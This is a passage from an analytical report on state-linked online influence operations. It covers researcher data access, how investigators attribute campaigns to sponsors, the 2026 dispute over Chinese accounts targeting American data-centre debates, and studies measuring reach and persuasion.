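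Nobody can now collect organic posts from 2019 in the way that Seckin and colleagues did. Their datasets remain available, but they replaced user names and web addresses with codes to protect privacy. Researchers therefore can't check whether the platform later suspended a control account for spam, so unlabelled spam networks will probably stay in the data. Researchers also keep testing new methods on the same campaigns, all of which end by 2020, so a method that does well on them may have been tuned to them.

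New claims are harder to check. After X's announcement about suspected Chinese accounts in August 2026, outsiders had to reconstruct what some of them had posted. Without a list of the accounts, they could not estimate how many belonged to genuine users, which Twitter's staff had been able to do for Hamilton 68. Reddit's 2018 list is still the only public set of long-term labels for that platform, so a Reddit detector can be tested only against IRA accounts.

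Approved researchers can get operation posts for a test from Meta's archive of removed posts. For organic posts, researchers can apply to use the Meta Content Library, which lets them search public posts on Facebook and Instagram. They would still have to match the two sets by subject and date themselves, and they would not see the private signals behind Meta's labels.

The European Union's Digital Services Act could give researchers access to some of those signals. Article 40 requires very large platforms to let qualifying researchers study public data. It also lets researchers vetted by a national regulator request internal data to study risks to the EU, such as threats to elections. The detailed rules for these requests took effect on 29 October 2025. Applicants must be independent of commercial interests and able to keep the data secure. A platform can ask the regulator to change a request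 that would expose trade secrets or weaken its security. The Commission's December 2025 fine on X was also for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

Vetted access under the European rules may let researchers examine why a platform called certain accounts an operation, which Twitter's public datasets never allowed. But the researchers can't publish what they see, so anyone who wanted to check their results would first have to apply for the same data. With Twitter's datasets, Silva, Mannocci, Liu and their colleagues could all run their methods on the same accounts, and anyone could recalculate their scores.

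## Who is behind an operation, and whom it reaches

An announcement that foreign accounts have joined a political argument usually combines four claims: the accounts are fake, they are connected, a particular sponsor directs them, and they have changed the debate. Investigators can be sure of the first two without knowing who the sponsor is, and they can identify the sponsor without knowing whether anybody read the posts.

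| Claim | Evidence that supports it | What people often mistake for evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The accounts are fake | Stolen or generated photographs, invented biographies, logins that contradict the stated location | Unpopular opinions, usernames with numbers in them |
| They are connected | Shared devices, servers or phone numbers; similar behaviour that chance and shared interests can't explain | The same slogan or hashtag |
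| A named sponsor directs them | Internal documents, payments, staff testimony, court filings | Posts that suit the sponsor, logins from the sponsor's country |
| They changed the debate | Attention from real users, then surveys or experiments that compare people who saw the posts with similar people who did not | The number of accounts, posts or followers |

### From a country to a sponsor

Platform records are better at showing where operators are than whom they work for. DiResta writes that IP addresses, device information and login patterns might have given Twitter confidence that a network was operating from China. These signals did not always establish who ran the network, whether the Chinese government directed it, or what the network was trying to accomplish.

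Investigators who trace a login to China still have to identify the operators, their employer and the employer's client before they can attribute the campaign to the Chinese government. They also need some sign that the client asked for that particular campaign. A company with government clients may have private ones too.

The wording in Meta's August 2026 report shows how far its investigators got in each case.

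| Network | Meta's finding | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Pages aimed at Hungary's election | Links to individuals in Russia | Whom they worked for |
| Freelancers in France and Spain | Likely working for Russian individuals | Who the clients were |
| Pages aimed at Ukraine, Moldova, the Middle East and Africa | Attributed to Russian individuals, some once suspected of ties to the IRA | Their present employer |
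| Personas aimed at Armenia's election | Attributed to ANO Dialog, which Moscow's city government founded in 2019 | Who, if anyone, in the Russian state ordered it |

In the same report, Meta traces three networks to people in Iran without naming an Iranian agency. Meta has not claimed that a state is responsible, though one may be.

Words such as "likely" are hard to compare between companies, which rarely attach numbers to them. American intelligence agencies have a standard in which "likely" means a probability of 55 to 80 per cent. They separately state their confidence in a judgement, based on the quality of the evidence. In January 2017 the CIA and the FBI had high confidence that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win the 2016 election, while the National Security Agency had moderate confidence.

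The best evidence about sponsors tends to come from inside an operation. In February 2018 American prosecutors charged 13 Russians and three companies over the IRA's work. The indictment quoted an employee telling a relative that the FBI had "busted our activity". Yevgeny Prigozhin, the businessman accused of funding the agency, denied any connection for years, then said in February 2023 that he had founded it. An indictment is still an allegation, though, and prosecutors dropped the charges against two of Prigozhin's companies in 2020, before a trial could test the evidence.

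Outsiders often mistake one signal for proof of something it does not measure. Between 7 and 11 October 2026, Ukrainian drones struck three data centres of the Russian technology company Yandex. Posts on X then claimed that accounts supporting Trump, the German party AfD and Britain's Reform UK had gone quiet, and that this showed Russians had been running them. Six of these posts drew 6.3 million views.

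Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* tested the viral claim. The most-cited chart showed automated traffic from Yandex's network, which comes mostly from the company's search crawler, and did not count social media accounts. On 11 October, 1,022 accounts in AfD communities posted 40,365 times, 4 per cent less than on the previous Sunday. Over the preceding 11 weeks, the Sunday total had risen or fallen by as much as 38 per cent. This is good evidence against the claim, but these communities could still contain Russian-run accounts that do not depend on Yandex.

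### The data-centre accounts

In 2026 the four claims became entangled in an American argument about data centres, the buildings full of computers on which AI services run.

On 10 June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that the company called "Data Center Bandwagon". The users wrote prompts in Simplified Chinese asking for short English comments, written as if by Americans, complaining that AI was raising household electricity bills. They also asked for comic strips, based on a real regional newspaper's reporting, about a power-grid operator's capacity auctions, in which it pays generators to be available in future. Accounts on X, probably fake, posted the results with hashtags such as #capacityauction and links to real news stories.

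X's announcement about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts followed on 27 August. X accused 200 of them of posting "in a manner that could manipulate a legitimate debate" and published screenshots of some posts, according to Fox Business' *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging*.

Darren Linvill of Clemson University then looked for the posts, and Business Insider reported his findings the next day. *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (Stan, 2026) describes his search. Clemson keeps data from suspended X accounts, so Linvill searched it for #capacityauction, a hashtag visible in X's screenshots. He found 90 posts, all from January. Each account had posted two or three times before X suspended it, and at least 59 accounts had received no engagement. Linvill said, "No real humans saw these posts about data centers."

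The evidence that the accounts in OpenAI's report were fake is strong, because the company could see operators in China asking for comments written in the voices of Americans. For the other accounts that X counted, the public has only X's statement that they were fake.

TechSpot's *X says China used hundreds of bot accounts to amplify fears* (2026) notes that at least two of X's example images had already appeared in OpenAI's report. The hashtag also matches, so the posts X displayed very probably came from the operation OpenAI had exposed in June. X has not explained what connects the 200 accounts to the other 199,800.

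Linvill's search was also incomplete. The 59 accounts are fewer than a third of the 200. If each posted at least twice, they produced at least 118 posts, so some must have lacked the hashtag. His findings describe the part of the network that an outsider could find.

OpenAI considered it likely that the operators worked for a private technology company with provincial-level government clients. It had seen the operators ask ChatGPT to write and polish work reports, including plans for evading Facebook's detection systems. OpenAI did not name the company or its clients, or say that a client had ordered the posts about data centres. It called the activity consistent with a commercial ecosystem that supports the Chinese state's priorities, which is a weaker claim than saying the state commissioned it.

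OpenAI was even less certain about another cluster in the report, "Tech and Tariffs", which criticised American trade and technology policy. Its users wrote like people who worked with China's public security system, and one described the accounts they controlled as a "water army", a common Chinese term for accounts that flood platforms, but OpenAI could not establish which institution the users belonged to.

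**Did they change the debate?** OpenAI found no evidence of meaningful breakout, and Linvill found almost no audience. But Americans did turn against data centres during this period. *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role* (Masley, 2026) cites two polls by the news outlet Heatmap. In August 2025 registered voters were evenly split over having a data centre near them, and by May 2026 opposition had reached 71 per cent.

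Nobody saw the January posts, so they can't have persuaded anyone, even though they fall between those polls. Opposition also kept growing after the posts stopped. In a University of Pennsylvania survey in early August 2026, 61 per cent of Americans opposed new data centres in their area, 12 points more than in February and March. Rising electricity prices are a likelier cause. TechSpot cites a Bloomberg finding that prices had risen by up to 267 per cent in areas near data centres.

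### Why opponents of data centres are not bots or dupes

Some supporters of data centres concluded that opposition to them was fake. In May 2026 Interior Secretary Doug Burgum called it "not organic and local" and said some of it was "foreign-sourced dark money" (Brumfiel, 2026, *The theory taking the rich by storm*). Kevin O'Leary, a television personality who had invested in a planned data centre in Utah, claimed that two local organisations were working for the Chinese government. One of them, Alliance for a Better Utah, reported revenue of around $200,000 in 2024, about as much as in other years of the past decade. O'Leary later said he had "no evidence", and he now faces a defamation suit (Richards, 2026, *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims*).

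Operators look for arguments that people already care about, so their arrival is a sign that an argument matters to people, not evidence that they started it. "The debate existed already," said Ben Nimmo, who leads threat investigations at OpenAI. If 61 per cent of American adults oppose a local data centre, that is roughly 160 million people, compared with the 200 accounts in X's announcement.

Opponents also can't have been duped by the operation unless it reached them, and nobody has found a route by which it did. An accurate claim remains accurate when a fake account repeats it, and several of the posts linked to local coverage of an auction that really had cleared at the highest price the rules allowed.

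Other evidence of foreign influence is broader but no stronger on this point. In July the New York Times reported that Alethea, a threat-intelligence company, had found pro-Russian accounts, Chinese state media and Iranian outlets criticising American data centres. Richards objects that most of this material was genuine American journalism that foreign outlets had translated or reposted, often for readers outside the United States. Alethea told Richards that its analysis "does not attempt to measure impact", although the company also warned in the analysis of stalled permits and radicalised opposition.

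Richards is right that an openly state-run broadcaster quoting Reuters differs from a fake account posing as a worried mother in Ohio. Alethea also found inauthentic pages that appeared to operate from Bangladesh, which Richards accepts are concerning.

Foreign funding is a separate allegation and needs its own evidence, such as tax filings or bank records. Masley, who is sceptical of the wider theory, accepts that a billionaire aligned with the Chinese Communist Party has funded activist groups that now campaign against data centres, and that the groups have succeeded in one or two places. If those groups hid their funding, they deceived the public, but that would not be evidence of deception by the residents who joined them or by the many opponents who have never heard of them.

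### The case for publishing

X's announcement received 3.2 million views, while the posts it exposed had almost none. The announcement spread the operators' cartoons far more widely than the operators had, and it gave supporters of data centres a reason to dismiss their opponents. For these reasons, a platform might reasonably prefer to remove such accounts quietly.

Companies still have good reasons to disclose operations. Without the searchable hashtag in screenshots that X had published, Linvill could not have shown that the operation had failed. Disclosure also lets other companies look for the part of a network on their own platforms, as Meta did when OpenAI told it about the International Burke Institute. A small operation may also be practice for a larger one. The operators OpenAI described were planning long-lived personas, backup accounts, advertisements and repeated tests of different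 topics.

How a company discloses an operation matters. OpenAI described what the operators had done, qualified its attribution and said it had found no meaningful breakout. X led with the figure of 200,000 and gave no engagement figures. Walker (2026) notes in *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* that organic opposition is "very real", but few people who see only the headline will learn that.

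Both companies also had a stake in the subject. OpenAI needs data centres, and accounts connected to the "Tech and Tariffs" cluster had falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. Elon Musk, who owns X, needs data centres for his AI businesses. These interests do not make either finding false, and OpenAI played down the effect of what it found, but they are a reason to give outside researchers the data, as Twitter used to do.

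### Measuring reach

Researchers can usually observe how far an operation's content travels, even when they can't tell whether it persuaded anyone. *The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020) sorts operations into six categories based on this spread.

| Category | How far the content has spread |
|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform |
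| Three | Several communities on several platforms |
| Four | Mainstream media |
| Five | Celebrities, politicians or other people with a large following |
| Six | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence |

An operation can climb the scale. For example, leaked documents on UK–US trade talks attracted little notice when they appeared on Reddit in 2019, but Labour leader Jeremy Corbyn later presented them at a press conference during the general election campaign, which fits Category Five.

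Analysts can apply the scale as soon as they find an operation, without surveying anyone, but it can give a misleading impression of the operation's size. A network that posts on three platforms and has no readers falls into Category Two, as does one that has spread through several real communities on a single platform. OpenAI rated "Tech and Tariffs" as Category One but gave "Data Center Bandwagon" no number. Analysts also have to separate the spread of an operation's content from the publicity that follows its exposure. Otherwise, the congressional letter that asked the FBI about foreign influence on data centres would raise a failed operation's rating towards Category Six.

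*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale works for operations that seek to go viral but is less useful for those that do not need wide exposure. The Russian videos about an extradition request, for example, could have succeeded by reaching a handful of officials.

Engagement counts measure an audience more directly. The last six datasets that Twitter released, in October 2022, came from networks that had targeted the American midterm elections, three connected to China and three to Iran. The Stanford Internet Observatory and the Digital Forensic Research Lab analysed them. DiResta reports that the networks produced 705,864 tweets, 84 per cent of which got no likes. Real Americans dominated the conversations that the networks were trying to enter.

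However, the most successful tweet had 31,303 engagements. Audience size typically varies greatly between an operation's posts, so looking only at the average or a typical post can miss the one that spread. Analysts need to examine the largest posts separately and check who reacted to them, because accounts in a network can like each other's posts.

Follower counts are harder to interpret. In August 2026 Meta reported an Iranian network of four Facebook and 31 Instagram accounts aimed at the United States. Its operators posed as activists, students and graphic designers in cities such as Atlanta and San Diego, and ran meme accounts that attacked Republicans and commented on immigration and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. About 79,400 accounts followed the Instagram accounts, or roughly 2,600 per account. A larger Iranian network that Meta removed in late 2025 had about 140 followers per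 Instagram account.

This network also did better than most with real users. A Meta spokesperson called its engagement "meaningful but limited", and Meta estimated its reach as "moderate", according to Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists*. The operators tagged politicians and journalists and messaged prominent figures to propose joint content, but none agreed. Meta did not publish the view or engagement counts behind these descriptions, so outsiders can't check them.

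Spending on advertisements does not reliably attract followers either. The Burke Institute network spent about $6,400 on advertisements and had at most about 400 followers, or at least $16 per follower. The freelancers in France and Spain spent about $21,400 and had around 190,000 followers, or about 11 cents per follower. These sums exclude wages and the cost of any purchased followers, and advertisements also reach people who never follow a Page.

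### Evidence on persuasion

SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues that influence is a change in behaviour, measured against what would probably have happened without the operation. Views and networks matter only if they help estimate that change. Few studies meet this standard, because researchers seldom know who saw an operation's posts.

The best-known attempt is a 2023 study of the IRA's Twitter accounts by Gregory Eady and colleagues, *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency Foreign Influence Campaign on Twitter*. They had survey answers from nearly 1,500 Americans at several points in the campaign, and permission to examine their Twitter accounts. They used the accounts each person followed to work out which IRA posts could have appeared in that person's feed. Then they tested whether people with more exposure changed their attitudes or voting more than people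 with less.

A 2023 study of Twitter users' exposure to Russia's Internet Research Agency (IRA) during the 2016 US election found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting. One per cent of users accounted for 70 per cent of the exposure, and exposure was concentrated among strong Republicans, most of whom would have voted for Trump anyway. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent could have seen about four IRA posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

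The study has important limits:

- It covers Twitter but not Facebook or Instagram, where the IRA was also very active.
- It counts posts that could have appeared in a feed, whether or not the person read them.
- It does not cover the emails that Russian military intelligence stole from Democrats and leaked, which received heavy news coverage.
- People chose whom to follow, so the researchers could only adjust for differences between more and less exposed users.

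Christopher Bail and colleagues reached a similar result in 2020 for a later period. They studied 1,239 American Twitter users in late 2017. Over a month, they found no substantial change in six measures of political attitudes and behaviour among users who had interacted with IRA accounts. Those who interacted most already had like-minded networks and a strong interest in politics.

Experiments produce much larger effects because participants have to read the material. In *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?* (2024), Josh Goldstein and colleagues gave Americans articles from real covert campaigns that investigators had traced to Russia or Iran. Among people who read no article on a subject, 24 per cent agreed with the propaganda's main claim, compared with 47 per cent of those who read the propaganda. Among those who read a version written by GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model,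 44 per cent agreed.

*Generative Propaganda* (Morgan Wack, Linvill and colleagues, 2025) followed a Russian-linked news site that began using AI to write its articles. The site then published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and a survey experiment found the new articles about as persuasive as the old ones.

These findings are compatible with those of Eady and colleagues. Covert propaganda can persuade people who read it, at least immediately afterwards and on subjects they know little about. Most operations fail because hardly anyone reads what they post. An operation's total effect depends on how many people read its posts and how much the posts persuade them.

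Computer models can estimate how an operation's posts might spread, but not whether they persuade. Di Marco and colleagues traced the reposts of individual tweets from Britain's 2019 election and counted how many ordinary users had reposted directly from a coordinated account. They divided this count by the most that the same number of coordinated accounts could have reached from the best positions in the chain. Suppose five people repost a tweet from its author, and three others repost it from one of those five. If the only coordinated account is the author, it reaches five ordinary users, which is the maximum, so it scores 1. If it is instead the reposter from whom three others reposted, it scores 3/5, or 0.6.

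Coordinated accounts had limited influence in the British data. Di Marco and colleagues studied operations that Twitter had attributed to states. They simulated how content might spread from each operation's accounts, from an equal number of the best-connected accounts, and from random ones. Results varied widely, but several operations matched or beat the best-connected accounts.

That result qualifies the view that operations reach almost nobody, but it does not show that their real reach is on the same scale. The simulation gives every link the same chance of passing content on. The networks contain only accounts that researchers had collected, so operation accounts are far more common in them than on Twitter as a whole. They make up 51 per cent of the accounts in the Spanish network and 37 per cent in one from the United Arab Emirates.

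### Effects that studies could miss

A small effect can matter in a close election and still be invisible in a survey. Trump's victory in 2016 depended on about 78,000 votes in Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, out of nearly 14 million, or roughly half a percentage point. A common rule of thumb for the number of people that a survey needs in each of two groups is

n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the share who would vote for a candidate anyway and d is the difference the researchers want to detect. With p at 0.5 and d at 0.005, each group needs about 160,000 people. Studies that interview the same people repeatedly need fewer, but nearly 1,500 is still far too few to detect a half-point change.

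Eady and colleagues' study therefore makes a large effect through Twitter unlikely but leaves a tiny one possible. The study's inability to detect a tiny effect is not evidence that one occurred, so it doesn't support the belief that Russia decided the election. Exposure was also concentrated among committed Republicans, which left few votes to change.

Other effects would not appear in a survey of opinions. Operators may want to exhaust or frighten one person. The users behind "Data Center Bandwagon" also asked ChatGPT for insults to post at Li Ying, a Chinese dissident abroad known as "Teacher Li", and ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on him. An effective campaign like this might silence one critic without changing anyone else's view of China. Operators may also reach the public through a journalist or politician who repeats their material, and a study of social media feeds would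 count people who hear it that way as unexposed.

Operations can also lead people to distrust genuine speech. In 2020 Facebook used the term "perception hacking" for attempts to exploit the public's fear of manipulation. On the eve of the 2018 midterm elections, for example, a website that claimed to speak for the IRA boasted of a large network of accounts and of influence over the result. Eady and colleagues suggest that the argument over Russia's role in 2016 may itself have damaged Americans' trust in their elections. A survey could measure that damage, but researchers would struggle to tell how much of it came from the operators and how much from politicians, journalists and platforms exaggerating the operators' success.
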